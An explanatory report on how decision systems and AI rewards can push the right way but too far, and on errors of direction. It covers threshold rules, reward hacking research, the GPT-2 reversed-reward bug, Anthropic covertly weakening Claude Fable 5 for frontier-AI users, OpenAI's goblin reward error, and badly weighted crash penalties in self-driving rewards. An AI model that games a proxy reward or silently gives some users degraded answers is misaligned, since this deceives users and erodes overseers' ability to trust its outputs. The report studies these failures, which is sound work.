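# Getting the Direction Right but the Degree Wrong in Aligned Decision Systems

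## Wrong direction and wrong degree

A decision system is a procedure, now usually software, that turns information about a person or situation into an action or recommendation. Banks use them to stop suspicious card payments, and hospitals use them to select patients for further tests. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, gives the example of the child protection service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm assigns risk scores to reports of child maltreatment. If the score exceeds a set limit, the service takes up the case automatically. Otherwise, a social worker decides based on the score and the other information on the case.

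Somebody had to choose that limit. The designer of a decision system is whoever chooses its objective (the quantity it maximises or minimises), its weights and its thresholds. A weight is a number that sets how much one goal or penalty counts relative to the others, and a threshold is the probability or score above which the system acts. The affected parties are the people whose lives or work the system's decisions change, whether or not they use it. In Allegheny County, they include both the social workers and the families in the reports.

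A system can fail the affected parties by pushing against what they want, or by pushing the way they want but too far or not far enough. Two parties disagree in direction, or sign, when one wants more of something than a stated baseline and the other wants less. They disagree in degree, or magnitude, when both want to move the same way from the baseline but prefer different stopping points. The baseline is the state of affairs from which one judges direction, usually the absence of the system. The choice of baseline matters more than one might expect, as a small model illustrates.

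### A model with two peaks

Suppose a system sets a level x, such as the number of reminders an app sends each week. The designer's loss is (x − 10)², so the designer is happiest at 10. The affected parties are the people who get the reminders. Their loss is (x − 4)², so they are happiest at 4. The baseline is 0, since there would be no reminders without the app.

| Level x | Designer's loss | Affected parties' loss | Designer's preferred move | Affected parties' preferred move |
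|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 16 | up | up |
| 2 | 64 | 4 | up | up |
| 4 | 36 | 0 | up | stay |
| 6 | 16 | 4 | up | down |
| 8 | 4 | 16 | up | down |
| 10 | 0 | 36 | stay | down |
| 12 | 4 | 64 | down | down |

Going from 0 to 1 cuts the designer's loss from 100 to 81 and the affected parties' loss from 16 to 9, and both sides welcome every further step up to 4. The step from 4 to 5 still cuts the designer's loss, from 36 to 25, but raises the affected parties' loss from 0 to 1. Everywhere between 4 and 10, the two sides want opposite moves. At 8, the affected parties' loss is back to 16, the same as with no system. At 10, the designer's favourite level, the affected parties' loss is 36, and they would rather the system did not exist, even though the designer moved from the baseline in the direction they wanted.

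When two parties prefer different levels and the current level lies between them, they also disagree about the direction of the next step. Whether their disagreement is called one of degree or direction depends on the baseline. If an app has sent 6 reminders a week for years and people have come to see that as normal, the designer and the affected parties will disagree about the direction of a move to 8, even though their loss functions haven't changed. Neither baseline is a mistake, but anyone who says that a system got "only" the degree wrong has to state which baseline they are using.

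A good reason to prefer the absence of the system as the default is that it settles whether people are better off with the system. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) uses this baseline to define "uplift", which a system achieves if every type of person can expect to do better with it than by choosing alone. In the model above, the affected parties gain at every level above 0 and below 8. The paper also shows that a system can help someone whose preferences it does not share. In its example, Alice chooses among three routes and picks the best one 90% of the time, but sometimes mistakes the second-best for it. A map service that ranks the routes differently shows her only her best and worst routes. She never confuses those two, so she now picks the best every time.

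The agreement up to 4, the opposition between 4 and 10 and the renewed agreement above 10 require only that each party has one favourite level and is worse off the further the system is from it in either direction. The break-even point at 8 also requires a symmetric loss, one that treats one reminder too many the same as one too few. If excess counts only a quarter as much as shortage for the affected parties, their loss at 10 is 9, and the designer's favourite level still leaves them better off than no system. If excess counts four times as much, the break-even point falls to 6. The distance between the two favourite levels matters too. If the affected parties preferred 6, they would lose 36 with no system and 16 at level 10. With a symmetric loss and a baseline of 0, the designer's favourite level does more harm than no system only when it is more than twice the level the affected parties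 prefer.

### Why the sign matters and the scale does not

Degree cannot mean how strongly a system pursues its objective if strength is the size of the numbers in that objective. Multiplying the designer's loss by 1,000 leaves its lowest point at 10, so a system that minimises the loss picks the same level. If the loss is multiplied by −1 instead, the system moves as far from 10 as it can.

Two utility functions express the same preferences if and only if multiplying one by a positive number and adding a constant gives the other. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) state this standard result from economics in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. Comparing two objectives number by number can therefore mislead badly. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that an objective and a large positive multiple of it can be arbitrarily far apart yet rank every course of action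 the same way, while a tiny objective and its negative are close together but rank everything in opposite order. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood therefore rescale both utility functions to a common form before measuring the distance between them. Their alignment score is 1 for identical preferences, 0 for opposite ones, and in between for disagreements in degree.

The remaining meanings of "degree" are a ratio of weights and the location of a peak, which are equivalent in the model. The designer's loss, (x − 10)², expands to x² − 20x + 100. The constant 100 doesn't affect any choice, so minimising this loss is the same as maximising 20x − x². This can be read as a benefit x with a weight of 20 and a penalty x² with a weight of 1. By the same algebra, the affected parties maximise 8x − x², so they care about the same benefit and penalty but weigh them 8 to 1 instead of 20 to 1. Each peak is at half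 the ratio, which puts the designer's at 10 and the affected parties' at 4.

### The threshold rule

Many systems face a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to block a payment or order a biopsy. Here degree takes the form of a threshold, and the threshold follows from the costs of the two possible mistakes. A false alarm is acting when there was no need, and a miss is failing to act when there was. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, each counted over and above what the right decision would have cost. Let p be the probability that there is a need to act. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and not acting has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is cheaper when

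(1 − p) × F < p × M, which rearranges to p > F / (F + M).

The threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a miss. Elkan (2001) concludes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that although a table of costs for a two-way choice has four entries, only one number derived from them matters for decisions. Doubling both costs, for example, doesn't change the threshold. As long as two parties each count a wrong decision as worse than the right one, their thresholds can differ only if they disagree about the ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm.

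That proviso separates disagreements in direction from disagreements in degree. If a party is better off with the action even when it isn't needed, that party's best policy is to act on everyone, as Elkan notes, however low the probability of need. Conversely, someone whom the action harms even when the alarm is correct will want the system never to act, and so disagrees in direction with any party who wants it to act at least sometimes.

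The costs must also share a baseline. Elkan gives the example of the published cost table for a well-known dataset on German loans. The table assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a customer who defaults, 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 to the other two cases. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whichever kind of customer it turned away, so the two entries for refusal should be equal. Whoever wrote the table measured the missed profit of 1 and the lost principal of 5 from different baselines.

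Suppose one party holds that a miss is as bad as 99 false alarms, so it acts when the risk is above 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. Another holds that a miss is as bad as 9 false alarms, so it acts when the risk is above 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Neither acts at a risk of 0.5%, and both act at 40%. At 5%, only the first party acts. Its expected loss, measured in false alarms, is 0.05 × 99 = 4.95 if it doesn't act and 0.95 if it does. The second party's expected loss is 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 if it doesn't act and also 0.95 if it does.

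Xu uses the term "disagreement interval" for the range of probabilities between two such cutoffs, where one party would act and the other would not. Xu defines an agent as more misaligned when the new interval contains the old one and extends beyond it. The model assumes that both parties switch from not acting to acting at some point as the probability rises, so they cannot disagree about direction.

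Such differences are common in medicine. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) discusses whether to biopsy men whose blood test suggests a possible prostate cancer. A doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer has a threshold of 10%, which means treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Doctors and patients can agree that cancers should be found and still choose different thresholds. A patient with young children may want a lower one, and an older patient who dislikes invasive procedures may want a higher one, though Vickers and colleagues consider any threshold above 20% unreasonable.

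A narrow disagreement interval can still do harm when the thing to detect is rare, because most people may fall within it. The interval here, from 1% to 10%, covers less than a tenth of the scale. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people have a risk of 30% and the other 900 have a risk of 3%. The table gives the expected total loss under three policies, measured in false alarms.

| Policy | False alarms | Misses | Cost if a miss counts as 99 | Cost if a miss counts as 9 |
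|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system, act on nobody | 0 | 57 | 5,643 | 513 |
| Act above 10% | 70 | 27 | 2,743 | 313 |
| Act above 1% | 943 | 0 | 943 | 943 |

Both parties prefer the 10% threshold to having no system. But if the designer is the party that counts a miss as 99, the system will act above 1%, and the other party will end up at 943, compared with 513 with no system. This is the same result as in the 10-against-4 model, in a setting where nobody chose a level and the designer chose only how much a miss counts.

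### Calibration

The threshold rule assumes that the probability p is known. A system has to estimate p, and errors in the estimate can shift the degree even when everyone agrees on how bad each kind of mistake is. A system is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about one in ten of the people it gives a 10% risk of having the disease turn out to have it.

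A model can rank patients correctly and still get their risks wrong. Vickers and colleagues consider what would happen if all of a good model's predictions were divided by ten. Patients at higher risk would still rank above patients at lower risk, so any measure of ranking would be unchanged. But a man with a 40% risk would be told that his risk was 4%, and if his threshold for a biopsy was 10%, he would decline it. No one would reach that threshold unless the original prediction was 100%. The error would affect decisions in the same way as an absurdly high threshold, even though no one had chosen one.

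Some cases are milder. Vickers and colleagues cite a prostate biopsy model that did worse than giving every man at elevated risk a biopsy, because it underestimated the risk of cancer. Elkan describes naive Bayes, a common and simple type of classifier, whose probabilities cluster near 0 and 1 even though it tends to rank cases correctly. Elkan suggests leaving the classifier unchanged and finding by experiment which score corresponds to the probability at which one wants to act.

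### Objectives that a system learns

Language models add another source of wrong degree, because the objective they are trained on is often itself learned. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number for each from a reward function, and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to earn a higher total. The true reward would measure what people want, but researchers know it only in experiments where they stipulate it. In practice, developers train on a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for the true one. For a language model, the proxy usually comes from a second model, called a reward model. People compare or rate the language model's answers, developers fit the reward model to those judgements, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score well. Developers usually add a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, a cost for moving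 the model's outputs away from those of the model it started as. The training objective is then the reward minus a weight times the penalty. Doubling the reward with the weight fixed has the same effect on the outcome as halving the weight, so here too only the ratio of the two matters.

A proxy of this kind behaves much like the designer's loss in the reminder model. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds this likeness into its definitions. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and counts a score as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that policy leads to. Average speed is a fair proxy for short commuting times as long as people drive as they usually do. The negative of the true reward is not a proxy, because it disagrees with the true reward in direction. The base policy also serves as the baseline for "reward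 hacking", which the paper defines as optimising a proxy and ending with less true reward than the base policy achieved. In the paper's simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and blood sugar control, and in its training from human feedback, the proxy correlated with the true reward at the outset, but optimising it without a penalty left the true reward below that baseline.

According to Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, a proxy that differs from the true reward merely in degree will still conflict with it somewhere, except in trivial cases. If the system may choose among all policies, including those that pick actions at random, and the two reward functions rank policies differently, and neither ranks all policies equally, then some switch from one policy to another raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. The practical question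 is whether the system ever makes such a switch.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) measures the gap between two reward functions as an angle, which is zero when both rank all policies alike. When the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, optimising the proxy almost always raises the true reward at first. Across the paper's experiments, which used small artificial environments with randomly drawn rewards, optimising harder then lowered the true reward in 19.3% of cases.

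### Related ideas under other names

The distinction between direction and degree has no settled name in the literature. Parts of it appear as "misweighting" in research on reward errors and as an adviser's "bias" in economic models of advice. Statistics has a closer parallel. In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) distinguish two ways a statistically significant estimate can mislead: it can have the wrong sign (a Type S error) or the wrong magnitude (a Type M error). They measure Type M error as the expected factor by which significant results exaggerate the true effect.

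Gelman and Carlin's main example is a 2007 study of 2,972 Americans, in which the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time and other parents 48%. Known influences mostly shift the sex ratio by about 1 percentage point or less, so a gap of 8 points is suspicious. Gelman and Carlin calculate that if the true difference were 1 point, a statistically significant result from a study of this size would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would overstate the effect eightfold on average. If the true difference were 0.1 points, the sign would be wrong 46% of the time and the average exaggeration would be 77-fold. More generally, they find that exaggeration becomes a problem once a study has less than a 50% chance of detecting the effect, and wrong signs become a problem only once that chance is below 10%.

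*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a later critique, argues that the two measures do little to help researchers design studies or interpret results, and recommends testing against a minimum effect and correcting inflated estimates instead. The more important limit for this report is that Gelman and Carlin compare an estimate with a fact, whereas a designer and the affected parties can have all their facts right and still want different thresholds.

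Measures of misalignment between agents account for differing wants, and some use weights, but a weighted measure can still miss a difference in degree. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) scores a population by drawing pairs of agents, human or artificial. For each pair, it multiplies the probability that the two agents' goals conflict by the geometric mean of the weights they give the matter, then averages over pairs and areas of concern. In one case, an autonomous car meets a pedestrian, and the two share all eight listed goals. Avoiding a collision with the pedestrian has a weight of 0.50 for the car and 0.99 for the pedestrian, while keeping an appropriate speed has weights of 0.30 and 0.01. The car therefore gives avoiding a collision less than twice the weight it gives speed, while the pedestrian gives it 99 times the weight. Despite this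 large difference in degree, the score for these shared goals is zero, because identical goals have zero conflict by definition. To get a score above zero, Kierans and colleagues also had to assume that the car and pedestrian conflict over how to avoid the accident.

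## Two cases of opposed direction in language models

In 2019, a bug at OpenAI made a language model pursue the opposite of what everyone involved wanted. In 2026, Anthropic deliberately made a model less useful to some of its users. Both look like failures of direction, but the second is harder to classify because Anthropic described its mistake as one of degree.

### The reversed reward in GPT-2

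In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used human judgements to further tune GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained to continue text from the internet. One task was to continue a book excerpt in a "positive and happy" way. Paid raters picked the best of four continuations, and the reward model was trained on their choices. When the tuning worked, raters preferred the tuned model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time.

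GPT-2 learned to maximise the reward minus the weighted KL penalty, or r − β × KL. The raters judged only style, so the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. In a test without the penalty, the model wrote strings of upbeat words such as "easily easily easily!"

While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues remark that this would usually produce incoherent text, but that the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. If the penalty changed sign twice, that would explain why the text stayed coherent. Reversing the whole score gives −r + β × KL, which rewards the model for moving away from normal writing. If the sign of the penalty inside the score also changes, the result is −(r + β × KL), or −r − β × KL, which reverses the reward but still penalises moving away from normal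 writing. Writer, in *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, the script of an explanatory video, reconstructs the bug the same way and suggests that someone may have deleted a single minus sign. OpenAI never published the exact error.

A small example shows how much that second change of sign matters. Suppose GPT-2 can continue an excerpt in four ways, and β is 0.5. Under the intended score, the best policy gives each continuation a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β). Reversing only the reward changes the exponent to −r/β.

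| Continuation | Reward r | Original probability | Intended score | Whole score reversed | Reward reversed, penalty intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 1 | 30% | 76% | 0% | 1% |
| Neutral | 0 | 69% | 24% | 0% | 14% |
| Sexually explicit | −3 | 1% | under 0.001% | 0% | 85% |
| Gibberish | −3 | one in a billion | almost 0% | 100% | almost 0% |

Explicit text and gibberish have the same reward here, so reversing the reward favours both equally. The model produces the explicit text because it is also penalised for straying from GPT-2, which would have written that continuation once in a hundred tries and the gibberish once in a billion.

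The raters' instructions explain why the real model settled on this kind of text. The researchers told raters to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative, and not to choose it even if its attitude was positive. This put explicit text at the bottom of the scale, which the bug reversed, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the excerpt. Without that instruction, the same bug would probably have produced sad or angry stories.

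The researchers were asleep while the model trained, and they noticed the problem only when training had finished. Afterwards they suggested a mechanism that would let any rater halt a run that was going wrong, like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line. According to Writer, OpenAI fixed the code and trained new models.

The researchers and raters wanted text that was more cheerful and less explicit than the original GPT-2's, and the tuned model moved the other way on both, so this is a plain case of wrong direction. No value of the weight β would have made the reversed run better than no tuning, because a larger β holds the model closer to the original GPT-2 and a smaller one lets it move further in the wrong direction.

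### The hidden restriction on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It has the same underlying weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners, but comes with extra safeguards. One of these applied to people developing frontier language models, meaning the most capable ones. According to the original system card (the document describing the model's tests and safeguards), quoted in Willison (2026), Fable would be less effective at tasks such as building the systems for a model's initial training, spreading that training over many computers, or designing AI chips. Anthropic would alter the user's prompt, steer the model's internal activity or make small changes to its weights, without telling the user. Fable would not refuse these requests or pass them to another model.

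Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The average doesn't show how much those organisations would be affected, which depends on their share of traffic. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations sent 0.1% of the traffic, Anthropic would be weakening its responses to 30% of their requests. If they sent 1% of the traffic, the figure would be 3%.

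Anthropic gave its reasons for the restriction in the system card and repeated them in the revised version, *System Card* (2026). It worried about speeding up AI development in general and about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without matching safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe these risks were. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but a technical restriction would also hold back the developers most willing to break those terms.

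The reason for secrecy was different. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces in a second post, Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. The company said a hidden safeguard can be targeted more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz explains that people who see a notice know exactly which requests set off the detector, so they can keep rewording a request until the notice disappears. The company therefore has to catch a much wider range of requests, including many harmless ones.

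The criticism began within hours. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Ready (2026) wrote as the developer of a small travel app whose search system includes a model Ready had trained. Ready argued that ordinary software companies now use techniques that only AI laboratories once used, and that Anthropic had not drawn a clear line between the two. If Claude gave bad advice about such a model, the user couldn't tell whether Claude was confused, the problem had no solution, or a hidden policy had taken effect.

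Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, objected more broadly in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Lambert called a model that becomes less intelligent without telling its user "categorically misaligned" and suspected Anthropic of protecting its market position. But Lambert accepted that the company had every right to its announced filters for biology and cybersecurity, and asked why it had not treated AI research the same way. Other critics objected to even a visible restriction. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's. Howard thought this would advance the frontier and increase the imbalance of power.

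On June 10, one day after the release, Anthropic apologised for having made "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the restriction visible. Its apps now send flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and notify the user, as they already did for Fable's biology filter. Developers who reach the model through their own software get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up another model to handle flagged requests.

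### What the apology covered

A rival developer and Anthropic disagree about how much Fable 5 should help with building frontier models. The baseline is the help the rival could get from Opus 4.8 without Fable 5. The rival wants more than that, and Anthropic doesn't. This is a borderline disagreement in direction because Anthropic prefers the baseline itself rather than a level below it. But at every level between the baseline and the most help Fable 5 can give, the rival wants more help and Anthropic wants to give less.

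The threshold rule points the same way, because a flag from Anthropic's detector harms a rival even when it is correct. A more accurate detector would be worse for the rival, because it would miss fewer of the rival's requests.

Ready, by contrast, disagrees with Anthropic in degree. A travel company that trains a small model to rank search results isn't the target, and a perfect detector would not flag it. Both Ready and Anthropic want few false alarms and clear notice when one occurs. They differ over how much speed and narrow targeting Anthropic should give up to provide that notice. The phrase "wrong tradeoff" describes the disagreement well, because Anthropic had given too little weight to users knowing what was happening to their requests.

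The apology therefore covered only the secrecy, and the restriction stayed in place. This met Lambert's request for a visible downgrade but didn't address Howard's objection. Willison welcomed the change but said dropping this category of refusals entirely would be much better. Anthropic can reduce false alarms by improving its detector, but that won't settle its conflict with the people it intends to stop, which requires one side to give way. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic is entitled to keep its product from helping competitors, suggests more open ways to do it, such as banning accounts or admitting only approved users.

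The 0.03% estimate applied to the hidden restriction. A visible one has to cover more requests, for the reasons Anthropic had given for hiding it, and a company spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined its detectors. Mowshowitz considers this trade-off worthwhile. He argues that users worrying about hidden interference in 3% of their queries does more harm than openly switching to Opus 4.8 in 0.3% of cases, ten times the original share. His figures are illustrative, but they account for a harm that the 0.03% estimate leaves out, the suspicion felt by users whose requests Anthropic never touched.

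Lambert's word "categorically" suggests that he thinks no gain in precision could justify secrecy. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic should never have hidden the restriction, but replies that every AI company suppresses some outputs without users seeing it, so critics and companies disagree only about how much of this is acceptable. The comparison is only partly convincing. Users can learn a model's general limits by working with it, because those limits apply to everyone, but they can't learn a limit this way if it applies only when a hidden detector fires and they then get a deliberately weaker answer under the same model's name.

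### Whether a wrong direction is easier to notice

The GPT-2 bug was obvious to anyone who read the output, because the model had gone wrong on every excerpt and the text was clearly not cheerful fiction. But the text was still fluent, so a check for fluency alone would have missed the bug. A bug that made the text incoherent would have been easier to catch.

An error of degree at the same company took much longer to trace. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI had trained its models to adopt a playful "Nerdy" personality when users selected it, and had unknowingly given especially high rewards to metaphors involving creatures. OpenAI wanted playful language but got too much of one kind. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, it found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, but this didn't look alarming, since a single goblin in an answer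 could be harmless or even charming. OpenAI found the link to the personality only after a further rise with GPT-5.4. "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it also overused the word.

The Fable restriction is a counterexample to the idea, suggested by these two cases, that errors of direction are easier to notice. It worked directly against some users, who had little chance of detecting it from the answers because it affected few requests and a weakened answer looks much like an ordinary mistake. The public learned of it because Anthropic had disclosed it. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the disclosure was on page 13 of a 319-page document. The GPT-2 bug was easy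 to notice because it drastically changed every output, which a reversed sign doesn't always do.

Even an obvious error can go uncorrected unless someone looks for it in time. In *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, an online discussion of the GPT-2 run, one participant argued that developers would notice a reversed objective early in training and switch the system off. Another argued that the real danger is a subtle flaw that nobody notices. A later section discusses a similar argument, that a nearly right objective could be worse than a reversed one. Others replied that a future system might learn faster than expected or have negligent developers. The GPT-2 run gives both sides some support. The error was unmistakable, but the training still ran to the end because the people who could have stopped it were asleep.

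## The price of a crash in rewards for self-driving cars

OpenAI found both the GPT-2 bug and the goblins by looking at what its models wrote. When a reward is an explicit formula, anyone can check its weights earlier by calculating how many points it gives a few imagined outcomes. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* for cars that learn to drive by reinforcement learning. They reviewed 19 papers and studied ten closely, mostly by writing to the authors, because only one of the ten had fully described its task. The calculation was possible for nine of the ten, but not for the other, in which the car apparently couldn't crash.

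### Parked, arrived or crashed

A driving reward usually adds up several terms, such as points for speed or progress and deductions for collisions or leaving the lane. For nine such rewards, Knox and colleagues estimated the total for a car that stays parked, one that reaches its destination, and one that drives well until it crashes halfway. They presume that any suitable group of people would rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain crash. Seven of the nine rewards give more points to the car that crashes than to the parked one. The table shows three of those seven, followed by the two that rank the outcomes correctly.

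| Task and year | Deduction for a crash | Parked | Crashed halfway | Arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City routes, 2017 | 0.00002 | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| City routes, 2018 | 100 | 0 | 16,900 | 36,000 |
| Roundabout, 2019 | 10 | −50 | 602 | 1,225 |
| Intersection, 2018 | 10 | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd, 2019 | 1,000 × (speed² + 0.5) | −120 | −2,342 | −31 |

The 2018 reward for city routes subtracts 100 points for hitting a vehicle, but this is small next to the points it adds for speed ten times a second, which total 18,000 over half a kilometre at 60 km/h. The intersection reward subtracts only 10 points for a crash, but that penalty is much heavier relative to the reward for arriving, which gives just 1 point before a small deduction for time.

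### How many crashes a reward allows

Ranking the three trips catches only the worst errors. A reward can put parking above a certain crash and still approve of a car that crashes every week. To measure this, Knox and colleagues calculate an indifference point, the probability p of arriving safely at which a drive is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

value of parking = p × value of arriving + (1 − p) × value of crashing.

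At that point there are p / (1 − p) successful trips for every crash, and the trip that crashes covers half the route, so the distance per crash is (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × the length of a trip.

Suppose a reward gives 0 for parking, +1 for a successful trip and −C for a crash. Driving and parking have equal expected reward when the probability of a successful trip is p = C / (C + 1). That is C successful trips for each crash, or one crash per C + 0.5 trip lengths if crashes happen halfway through a trip on average. If trips are 1 km long and C is 10, driving has the higher expected reward as long as the car averages more than 10.5 km between crashes. Raising that threshold to 500,000 km requires a C of about 500,000. This is the threshold rule again, with parking as the action. Parking unnecessarily loses 1 and crashing loses C, so the car should stay parked when the probability of a crash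 is above 1 / (1 + C).

Many reward functions give points for progress along the way, so a car that crashes halfway keeps half its points. If a full trip earns S points and parking earns none, the crashed trip is worth S/2 − C, and the formula simplifies to one crash per C / S trip lengths. The penalty must then equal the points the car would earn over the distance it should cover between crashes. The 2017 reward for city routes gives about 1 point per metre, so a standard of one crash per 500,000 km would require a penalty of about 500 million points. The actual penalty was 0.00002, plus 2 points if the car left its lane completely.

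The two rewards that pass the ranking test also break even at high crash rates. The reward for intersections breaks even at p = 83.5%, or about five successful 20-metre turns per crash, which is one crash per 0.11 km. The reward for driving through a crowd breaks even at 96.2%, or one crash per 1.02 km.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often Americans aged 16 and 17 crash when sober and when drunk. The law lets them drive sober but not drunk, so the two rates give very rough bounds on the risk that American society accepts. Even the strictest of the nine rewards, for driving through a crowd, allows a policy that crashes about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers.

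That factor depends on some generous and some harsh assumptions. The human figures count only crashes reported to the police, whereas a simulated collision may be a scrape. The strictest reward also includes a penalty that grows with the square of the speed. Knox and colleagues assumed a crash at the car's average speed of 1.35 metres per second, about walking pace. For a crash at 36 km/h, with everything else unchanged, the same formula allows one crash per 45 km, which is much stricter but still about 45 times the drunk teenager's rate.

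### Right sign, wrong size

One of the nine rewards comes from a racing video game and has no crash term, and Knox and colleagues say that nobody should judge it by the standards of real roads. The other eight all take points off for a crash. Their designers and the public therefore agree in direction, since both want more completed trips and fewer collisions, but they disagree in degree about how many completed trips offset one collision. Six of these eight rewards give a higher score to a drive that is certain to crash than to a car that stays parked. As in the reminder model, a large enough error of degree leaves people worse off than the baseline, which here is the parked car.

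A reward that ranks outcomes this badly may still produce a decent driver, because all nine rewards give the most points for arriving safely. The size of the crash penalty matters when speed and safety conflict, for example when a car could overtake before a blind bend. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated car with up to 100 points for completing its route and a deduction of 1 for a collision, which also ended the trip. This reward fails the test above because a crash halfway earns 49 points, while parking earns 0. But the car scored 64 out of 100 on a hard driving benchmark, 42 and 57 points more than two earlier learned drivers whose rewards had many more terms.

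Most of the deterrent in this design is the reward for the rest of the route, which the car loses when it crashes. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports the same effect. Its car learned to drive safely even with a crash penalty of zero, as long as a collision ended all further reward. But a penalty of this kind shrinks as the car nears its destination, while the harm to a pedestrian it hits does not. In *CaRL*, a car that crashes after a tenth of the route loses 91 points compared with finishing, and one that crashes in the last hundredth loses about 2.

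### The car that never moves

The usual objection to setting the crash penalty at 500,000 points is that the car would learn to stay parked. Early in training, a car that crashes on half its trips can expect to lose about 250,000 points each time it drives and nothing when it parks.

In practice, large crash penalties have made self-driving cars too cautious. *CaRL* keeps its deduction for a crash small so that, early in training, the car doesn't lose points for starting to drive. In *DriveMind* (2025), cars trained with collision penalties and no reward for progress, the extreme case of a heavy weight, ended up nearly standing still. Another reward function in the same comparison rewarded driving forward, but its large safety penalties often made the car overly cautious.

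Knox and colleagues reply that a car this bad should stay parked, and that a reward favoring this is correct. The difficulty is in learning, so the solution should be there too. A designer could begin with a policy that already drives fairly well, perhaps one trained to copy human drivers, or could use a small crash weight as a temporary training aid and raise it as the car improves, until it reaches the value people actually want. In the simple example, driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked at C = 1 if the car crashes on fewer than half its trips, at C = 9 if it crashes on fewer than one in ten, and at C = 99 if it crashes on fewer than one in a hundred.

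The reply is persuasive about what a reward should contain, but Knox and colleagues didn't test it and list a demonstration as future work. Designers may not feel much need for one, because the lenient penalty in *CaRL* produced a better driver than the more elaborate rewards did.

### Setting weights by trial and error

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had trained a car on a weighted sum, then changed the weights or terms until the car drove satisfactorily. This may help explain the low crash penalties. If a weak learner stays parked to avoid crashing, a designer who adjusts the weights to get it moving will tend to lower the crash penalty.

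The resulting weights suit the algorithm, roads and length of training that the designer happened to use, and nobody knows how they will work elsewhere. Knox and colleagues accept such tuning for temporary hints that help a car learn, and when watching the car changes the designer's mind about what good driving is. Otherwise, they suggest expressing every outcome in money to avoid arbitrary weights. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If everyone concerned gains a total of $10 from a trip, one death cancels the benefit of 1.16 million trips. Fines, delays and frightened passengers are harder to price.

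Language models have since taken over much of the trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes a reward, trains a simulated robot on it and revises it based on the results. Later rounds mostly adjust the weights and bring diminishing returns. Even with this automation, one robot trained to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the task's standard reward while at one point pressing on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

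### Driving styles that users can adjust

Some recent systems let the passenger set some of the reward weights. Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, trained a single policy that takes the weights for speed, comfort, efficiency and aggressiveness as inputs, so a user can change them during a drive. On one test turn, sideways acceleration peaked at 4.2 m/s² with all the weight on aggressiveness and 0.9 m/s² with all the weight on comfort. The user can't change the collision penalty, which is part of a separate core reward. The system is far from ready for real roads because it ignores traffic lights and completed an average of 57% of its routes in simulation.

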